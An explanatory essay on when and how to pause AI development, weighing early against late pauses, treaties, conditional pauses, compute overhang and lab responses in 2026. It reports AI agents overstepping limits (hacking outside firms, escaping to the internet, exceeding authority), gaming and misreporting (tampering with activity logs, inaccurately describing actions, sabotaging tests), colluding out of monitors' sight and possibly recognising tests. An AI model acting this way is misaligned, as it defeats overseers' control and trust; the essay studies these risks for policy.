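Companies use their best AI systems internally well before launch, but in Bostrom's model of a late pause, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. By Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 AI agents work on its research and engineering at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week, and staff review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that at that rate, reviewing 5,000 flags from a serious incident could take years, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

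Those who favour slowing down earlier worry that a misaligned AI could use its position to poison its successor's training data or sabotage the tests that would expose it. The successor would be more capable but have the same fault, and could do the same to the next model. Companies still leave the most important decisions to people, but those people may not exercise much independent judgement. In a recent Anthropic trial, researchers secretly told participants' AI agents to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

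Sealing the laboratory may also be difficult. Chan and colleagues write that in OpenAI's July 2026 breach, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

A pause after AGI would have to cover companies' internal use of their models as well as public release, except for the safety research that justifies the pause. If a company withholds a new model from the public but uses thousands of copies to help build the next one, it has delayed deployment in the usual sense, but it hasn't stopped the use that worries Pistillo and colleagues most.

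Companies could take precautions with their own AI systems without everyone having to slow down now. They could disconnect some systems from outside networks, limit the computing power that agents can use without approval, and name the decisions that only people may make. But these precautions reduce speed. Anthropic has found that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input, so removing the wait entirely would make them about five times as fast. A company in a race will be tempted to do that. Rules on internal use are therefore a modest slowdown in themselves, which governments could start before AGI.

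### Work that takes years

A late slowdown by more than one country would need an agreement and a way to check compliance. One participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that even nuclear arms treaties between two countries take years of preparation, then three or four years of negotiation. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

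If a treaty takes four years and AGI is three years away, a plan to use the treaty just before AGI will fail. Cutting the pace of development by a third would stretch the three years to four and a half, long enough to complete the treaty. In this case, the early slowdown is valuable mainly because it makes the late one possible. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, recommends joint action by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

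Diplomats can also negotiate while companies continue at full speed. If AGI is ten years away and a treaty takes four years to negotiate, talks need to start early, but companies don't need to slow down now. Inspections, reporting rules and tests of monitoring equipment reduce anyone's lead only slightly, and people who disagree about when to pause can support all of them.

Some safety research also has to be done in sequence. If a method needs four six-month trials, one after another, a one-year pause just before AGI leaves it half finished. Slowing down earlier helps if researchers can run the first trials on existing models, but not if every trial requires something close to AGI.

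Capabilities research has slow steps too. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, so if AI can't shorten such steps, the last stretch will be longer and a late pause easier to arrange. The worst combination is fast progress in capabilities and slow progress in protection, and they give engineered diseases as an example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

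### Those who would stop now

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely. Both proposals would start the slowdown without waiting for the moment when it would be most productive, because misjudging that moment might leave no chance to try again.

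The advocate who listed the conditions for a successful late pause compares AI development to a runaway train entering fog. There may be no cliff ahead, but if there is, anyone who waits to see it will brake too late. He also thinks stopping gets harder every day, as AI companies grow richer, build more data centres and become more important to the economy. Supporters of waiting usually expect clearer danger to make people more willing to stop. Both effects might occur, leaving the public more eager for a halt but less able to impose one.

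Comparing one early year with one late year is somewhat unfair to this position, because its supporters want a halt that lasts as long as necessary. Suppose an open-ended halt would remove 25 of the 30 points of risk. With a 10 per cent chance of happening, it would remove 2.5 points on average, slightly less than the 3 points from a late year that would remove 15 and has a 20 per cent chance. With a 15 per cent chance, the open-ended halt would remove more. Small differences in political optimism can therefore change which option looks better, and nobody can measure such chances well. A long halt would also lead to many more deaths by delaying medicine, which these figures don't include.

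Campaigning for an immediate halt may produce a much weaker pause. The same advocate concedes that a pause by the United States alone would last a few months, or a few years with luck, before other countries caught up. Such a pause would be closer to the single early year in the calculation than to the treaty he wants.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause starts when a model reaches a specified capability, rather than on a chosen date. One contribution to the 2023 debate gave the example of a model that could do 80 per cent of the tasks needed to copy itself without human help, with 80 per cent reliability. Its developer would then have to stop making more capable models until it could show that they wouldn't cause the harm associated with self-copying.

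This policy has two advantages over an immediate halt. Researchers get better models to study, and the policy should attract broader support, because many people who would oppose stopping current work would agree not to build something very dangerous. The contributor also expected it to give researchers more time in total, since clear evidence of danger should make people accept a longer pause. He admitted that developers might find it easier to game than a simple ban, and that AI might become dangerous before meeting the condition. A low threshold would reduce the second risk but cause more false alarms.

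Another supporter, who disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, said he would prefer the whole world to pause at once, including work on better chips and algorithms. But he feared that campaigning for this might lead to a partial pause that let that work continue. He therefore backed responsible scaling policies, in which companies say what protections they need before they build or use more capable models. He thought these policies could win over people who disagree about the size of the risk, but that governments would still have to impose stricter rules.

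Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-writer Gabe attacked such policies for giving companies permission to keep going. They thought that all progress towards AGI should already have stopped. They complained that many people in AI safety privately agreed but promoted the policies because a halt seemed unrealistic. They thought this made a halt less likely, because politicians concluded that experts had found an acceptable way to continue and that people who wanted to stop were a fringe.

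One reader replied that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That addresses the accusation of lying, but not the worry about the effect on politicians. If a company sets the condition for a pause, measures whether it has been met and decides what happens next, the pause may never begin. The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold shows how much it matters who judges whether a threshold has been met, since the company had far more of the evidence than the public did. Giving an outside body the same access and the power to order a halt would address much of the criticism.

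### When one slowdown makes another likelier

An early slowdown does not always rule out a later one. For example, the inspectors who enforce a mild legal limit today could enforce a stricter one near AGI. The calculation so far has treated the two slowdowns as alternatives, which is right for a company using up its lead and may be right for political support if voters will tolerate only so much delay.

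Suppose that without an early slowdown, a year-long slowdown later on has a 50 per cent chance of happening. An early year-long slowdown reduces the risk from 30 to 27 per cent and may also change the chance of a late one. The table shows the average risk that remains if a late slowdown removes half of the risk or only a fifth of it.

| Policy | Chance of a late year | Risk left if a late year removes half | Risk left if a late year removes a fifth |
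|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No early year | 50% | 22.5% | 27.0% |
| Early year that greatly reduces later support | 20% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| Early year that somewhat reduces later support | 33% | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Early year that makes no difference later | 50% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Early year that builds later support | 70% | 17.6% | 23.2% |

If a year-long slowdown late in development would halve the risk, an early one is worth taking as long as it doesn't push the chance of the late one below a third. If the late slowdown would remove only a fifth of the risk, the early one is at least as good even if it destroys all support for a later one. The argument for waiting to slow down therefore holds only if late research is much more productive than early research and slowing down early greatly reduces the chance of slowing down again.

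An early pause that looks pointless could make later ones harder to pass. If governments pause AI development for six months, nothing terrible happens and researchers have few results to show, voters may decide that the experts exaggerated the danger. Companies would then find it easier to defeat the next proposal, perhaps when a pause mattered most. This could happen even if the early pause had worked, because people don't see the accident it prevented.

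Whether an early slowdown later looks like a mistake probably depends on what people ask for. A halt justified by a prediction of imminent disaster will look foolish if the disaster doesn't come. A slowdown meant to give inspectors time to set up, with a published list of what they have to finish, can meet its goal whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. It would also leave working inspections in place, which a later pause would need.

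## Who could slow down at the final stage, and what happens when the pause ends

A late pause needs someone able and willing to order it. According to Bostrom, the leading developer can use up its lead by pausing, a government can impose a moratorium, or several governments can agree on a prohibition.

### A leader that waits

A company that reaches AGI first can hold the system back while its rivals catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it requires no regulator and ends on its own once a competitor reaches the same level, which makes it unlikely to become a permanent ban. If the evidence of danger is strong enough, the competitor may agree to stop as well, perhaps with some government encouragement. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and five months ahead of the next, persuading the nearest rival to join would lengthen the pause from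 three months to five.

The weakness of relying on the leader to pause is that leads are short. In early 2026, Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was a few months. Leads can also shrink as AI speeds up research. A rival that would need six months to reach where the leader is now needs only three if its AI systems double its pace. Companies keep their best models to themselves for a while, so the leader has to guess how long it can safely wait.

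A company that can pause for only a few months has to choose when to do it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends continuing until AI is just capable enough to take over the work of making its successors safe, then pausing to make that handover as safe as possible. The plan accepts some risk of losing control before then, because pausing earlier would use up time the company will need later. It allows an earlier pause if methods of controlling AI stop working sooner.

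The leader may also decide not to pause. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That makes sense for a company worried about letting careless rivals shape the future, but if nobody is clearly ahead, every company can give the same reason for continuing.

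### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had trained for long tasks and released to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment.

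OpenAI imposed larger halts after the July breach, in which its agents hacked into outside companies. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

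The other trigger was Astra, the company's next model. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability the company calls "critical", meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. No government ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

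OpenAI spent most of the time securing its own laboratory. Engineers isolated the environments where models run code, restricted internet access and removed shared services that agents might exploit. They also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they have to pause the activity.

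The company also did some alignment work, such as training models to be more honest about their actions. It moved safety research into the new environments first, which suggests that the halt had delayed some of that research too. This work was only partly the kind of study Gloor had in mind, because researchers worked on stopping models from escaping and apparently spent much less time finding out what the models valued.

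Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who thought the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Because the monitoring is permanent, it may cost more in the long run and slow development more than a two-week pause. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed number of chips, that work would go at about 83 per cent of its former speed, the equivalent of losing two months a year.

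OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was OpenAI's most aligned model so far. One test gave models extremely hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so it is impossible to tell how much the pause contributed. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

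On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI had just paused at roughly the stage Bostrom recommends, but only briefly. It released Astra less than four weeks after announcing the delay, whereas the fastest period of safety progress in Bostrom's model lasts 3.6 months.

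About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access despite the new precautions. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped.

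OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when the danger justified pausing and when it was safe to restart.

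During the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in internal tests the model exceeded its authority without asking and sometimes failed to say accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the failures while continuing to refine the underlying model. Less than a month before, the company had praised the earlier Astra model for staying within its limits. Good behaviour in one model evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next, even when the same company builds both within weeks.

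Anthropic at first reacted differently, saying in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which gave them a reason to avoid falling behind. Anthropic still held back some of its work that year, including the pretraining of its next model.

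By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a slower pace. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for every company to host outside evaluators, for companies to coordinate, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own to hosting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can tell the public that a company is taking too much risk, but they can't stop that company's competitors. The employees who signed the July letter had already turned to the US government for that reason.

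### A government moratorium

A government can keep a moratorium in place long after the leading company's rivals would have caught up. It might act after an accident, a warning from experts or a public campaign. Bostrom thinks officials who adopt a halt as a practical measure are more likely to lift it in time than politicians who respond to a movement that has made superintelligence itself unacceptable. The moratorium ends when the government repeals it or decides that developers have met its conditions, which may happen much later than it should.

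A badly designed law might slow useful products without reducing the main dangers, while companies put their effort into paperwork. Development might also continue elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, Belrose predicted in the 2023 debate that illegal laboratories would operate inside countries that had paused, using rented computers in countries that hadn't. The researchers least concerned about safety could work remotely for foreign companies.

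Bostrom also worries that an exemption for national security could push AI development out of civilian companies and into the armed forces, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. A small group might then find it easier to use AI to seize power, the danger Davidson thought could be worse than an AI takeover.

A government could permit AGI once developers met certain safety standards, instead of banning it. Bostrom thinks this could be better in theory, but doubts that officials could write precise enough criteria. More modest rules are easier to specify. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI supports amending a California law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training. This requirement wouldn't stop any training by itself, but it could help officials notice when they needed to stop it.

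### An international agreement

A US Treasury official said that America can't pause because China won't. No American law can solve that problem, but an international prohibition could bind both countries. If it covered military projects, it would also close the national security loophole. It would last as long as the main powers enforced it.

Bostrom sees a dilemma in enforcing a pause. Tight global control would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, so a temporary ban might become permanent, and the system of control might eventually turn into a worldwide tyranny. If control were loose, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Governments might cheat because they expected others to, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

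In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe thought a pause was impossible, given how many countries had built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied that treaties had limited nuclear arsenals and kept the weapons from spreading further, and he pointed to successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. The discussion persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought, though still possible.

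Chips may be easier to control than ideas. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* argues that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to cooperate. Large training runs also need special buildings and enormous amounts of electricity, which are hard to hide. PauseAI proposes economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force against countries that break the treaty. But Alexander expects China's own chips to become good enough eventually, so control over the chip supply would probably weaken.

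Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement for the final stage. If American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could visit the biggest AI data centres to check that they were idle. Such a pause would avoid many of the problems of a long ban, although someone would still have to arrange the inspections in advance.

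Campaigns for a pause can do harm even if governments don't agree to one. If no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who predicted one. The campaign might persuade governments that AI is a strategic prize and make them compete harder for it. Some supporters might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against their critics and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom mentions these risks, but also that opponents of a pause might agree to spend more on safety research as a compromise.

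### How much time each approach could provide

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how long safety researchers would have under different levels of political will. Plan A depends on strong international cooperation, Plan B on the US government, and Plan C on a company willing to use up its lead over competitors on safety work. Plan D depends on a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and almost no institutional support.

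The table combines his estimates with two assumptions about research that are not his. One follows Bostrom's model, in which progress is very fast just after AGI arrives, then slows to 5 per cent and later 2 per cent a year. The other assumes that research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Both start with a 30 per cent risk.

| Plan | Time available | Risk left with fast progress after AGI | Risk left with steady progress |
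|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: international cooperation | 10 years | 11% | 10% |
| B: US government action | 1 to 3 years | 17% to 14% | 27% to 22% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 2 to 9 months | 25% to 18% | 29% to 28% |

If Bostrom is right about the burst of safety progress, a company with a nine-month lead could remove about 12 points of risk without a treaty, and a ten-year agreement would remove only about 7 more. If progress is steady, the company could remove little more than 2 points, and almost all the benefit would require governments to act. People who doubt the burst therefore have much more reason to pursue diplomacy.

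This comparison makes Plan C look better than it should, because a company racing to keep ahead may not use its time as well as a large international project would. Greenblatt expects the company to hand safety work over to AI quickly, perhaps with improvised methods. He also imagines Plan A as slow, controlled AI development over the decade, so researchers wouldn't have a finished AGI to work on for all ten years.

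OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day pause add up to 25 days, less than half of Plan C's shortest time. The hold on its largest run lasted longer, but the company kept developing products and doing other research. If this is what a leading company does after a major breach, nine months looks optimistic unless its leaders become much more worried or its rivals agree to wait.

### What accumulates during a halt

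The results of a training run depend on how many chips a company has, how fast they are, and how efficiently its methods use them. A ban on large runs doesn't necessarily stop any of these from improving. Chipmakers can still design better chips, and researchers can still test better methods on small models. These gains create an overhang, meaning that companies can train more capable models than before as soon as the ban ends.

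The first model after the halt may be no more capable than the one people would have had by then anyway. The danger is that nobody will have built the models in between, so researchers won't have had a chance to find faults in those weaker models, and society won't have adapted to them.

Let h be the time in which chips double their performance for a given price, and a the time in which better methods halve the computing needed for a given result. After a halt of T years, the same budget goes further by a factor of:

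J = 2^(T/h) × 2^(T/a)

Belrose assumed that h is 2.5 years, the figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2021. Barnett cited a computer vision estimate of about nine months for a, with wide uncertainty. Both figures are old, and methods for training language models may improve at a different rate, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

| Length of halt | Better chips only | Better chips and methods | Better chips, with methods improving half as fast |
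|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 days | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.02 times |
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 37 times | 9 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 165,000 times | 1,600 times |

If each new generation of models normally uses the equivalent of ten times as much computing as the last, a one-year halt would skip about half a generation, and a three-year halt about one and a half. An 11-day pause like OpenAI's in September would make almost no difference. The ten-year figure depends heavily on how fast methods improve without large models to test them on, and nobody knows how long the old rate could continue that way.

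The table assumes a fixed budget, but companies can accumulate chips. In the newsletter *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI announced that it was joining a project in Ohio to build data centres with about 8 gigawatts of capacity. A company that keeps building during a pause could make its next training run much larger than the last.

Defenders of a pause reply that a halt also removes much of the reason to invest. Companies buy chips partly to train models they can sell. If they can't train new models, they may buy fewer chips, which would leave chipmakers with less money and less reason to develop better chips. Suppose a ten-year ban lengthened the doubling time of chip performance from 2.5 years to five and stopped progress in methods entirely. When the ban ended, a fixed budget would buy only four times as much computing power, a much smaller jump than after three years of uninterrupted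 progress in chips and methods.

That example favors the reply more than is realistic, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models. The effect on investment would depend on how long people expected the ban to last. Nobody would cancel a chip factory because of a three-month pause, but not much would accumulate in that time. At the rates in the table, a fixed budget would go about 1.35 times as far by the end of it. A longer ban allows more to accumulate but is also more likely to discourage investment, so its effect is harder to predict.

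A short pause in the final stage could still create a large overhang if AI was already speeding up research. Suppose AI systems sped up progress in training methods tenfold and kept working on them during a three-month halt in training. They would make two and a half years' worth of progress, enough to cut the computing needed for a given result to a tenth. Better chips would add only about 7 per cent. A late pause would therefore have to restrict research on training methods as well as large training runs. Inspectors would find this difficult, because researchers can test new methods on small models and safety research may need similar experiments.

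PauseAI calls an overhang a serious concern, although it thinks there are strong arguments that one won't happen. It would extend the pause to relevant improvements in chips and methods, but admits that the limits on methods would be harder to enforce.

### Restarting without a jump

Regulators could reduce the danger by letting companies use the accumulated improvements in stages. They could raise the permitted size of a training run gradually and test each new model before allowing a larger one. If a three-year halt had made a fixed budget 37 times as effective, doubling the limit every two months would spread the jump over about ten months. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it tested its models and safeguards with smaller runs before restarting the largest.

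Competition makes a gradual restart difficult. Belrose argued that progress in countries outside a pause sets a deadline for lifting it, because the pause fails once they catch up. Political pressure to restart would increase as the deadline approached, and the countries taking part might disagree about when. A company using its lead to pause faces a similar deadline. If its lead is three months and it wants one month for a gradual restart, it can pause completely for only two.

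Bostrom worries that the pause itself could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic, so that they fight harder over limited resources. It would also prolong people's exposure to dangers from existing AI, some of which better AI might help reduce.

### Pauses that never end

In 2023, Barnett warned that governments might never lift a pause meant to be temporary. He acknowledged that some moratoriums had been short, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a lasting treaty in 1963. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for what it said would be three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Strict rules can have the same effect without an official ban. New nuclear plants are legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has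 hardly changed since 1990.

These examples show that a temporary halt can become permanent, but they give little evidence of how often that happens. AI might also be different because a country that broke a ban could gain so much. Barnett made this point himself, comparing AI to tax havens, which survive because each country profits from being one, even though most governments want to eliminate them. He concluded that a very long pause would require something close to a world government.

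He expected the surveillance to become more intrusive over time. Training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 operations, based on one estimate of the human brain's computing power. That much computation cost roughly $1 million in 2023. If a treaty made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary hardware progress could cancel the increase within about a decade. Enforcers would then have to watch much smaller computers as well as data centres.

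Barnett also thought governments might keep extending an AI pause, because many people worry that an AI will hide its intentions and may not accept any test as proof that it is safe. Meanwhile, chips and methods would keep improving, and the growing overhang would make restarting more frightening.

Alexander thinks it more likely that governments would never sign such a treaty, or that it wouldn't work. People who dislike AI may stop supporting a ban once it affects their laptops. An online forecasting tool predicted transformative AI in 2040, and he couldn't push that date past 2070 even with drastic limits on computing power. But he isn't entirely reassured, because people a century ago would hardly have believed California could come so close to banning new houses.

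He fears a permanent ban because, although he puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, he thinks that without AI humanity is more likely than not to be dead or in serious decline within a century. He therefore sees more promise in short, carefully designed pauses. Manheim came to agree with Barnett that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but still doubted that governments would keep a policy in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

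Bostrom describes a more psychological way a pause could last forever. A person may sincerely intend to swim but hesitate at the edge of cold water, because the discomfort feels much worse when it is immediate. Suppose that launching AGI would bring benefits worth 15 units, and that people count the danger as 10 units when the launch is a year away but 20 when it is tomorrow. They will always favour launching next year, then postpone again when next year comes.

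Something similar could happen without anyone changing their mind. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they can wait decades for a safer launch. By then, younger people may have replaced them and want to wait longer. Bostrom thinks that competition would usually prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers might keep postponing the launch.

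His own formula suggests that this kind of delay has a limit. In the main example from his model, leaving the decision to people with only a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of dying would add about 15 years to the wait. An endless delay would need something more, such as the swimmer's reluctance or a standard of proof that no developer can meet.

PauseAI proposes stating the conditions for restarting in advance. It wants development to resume when there is broad technical and democratic consensus that developers can build such systems safely. It would also leave most specialised AI unrestricted and allow some approved training runs, so that researchers could keep learning from larger models. If that didn't produce enough progress, it suggests that humans could try increasing their own intelligence by other means.

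PauseAI speaks of waiting until provably safe AI becomes possible, but Barnett objects that this may take decades or even centuries. Alternatively, a pause could expire after, say, six months unless legislators vote to renew it, so supporters would have to show that more time was still useful. That might suit a short halt near AGI, when research is moving quickly. It would not satisfy PauseAI, whose greatest fear is that companies will restart before anyone knows how to make the next system safe.
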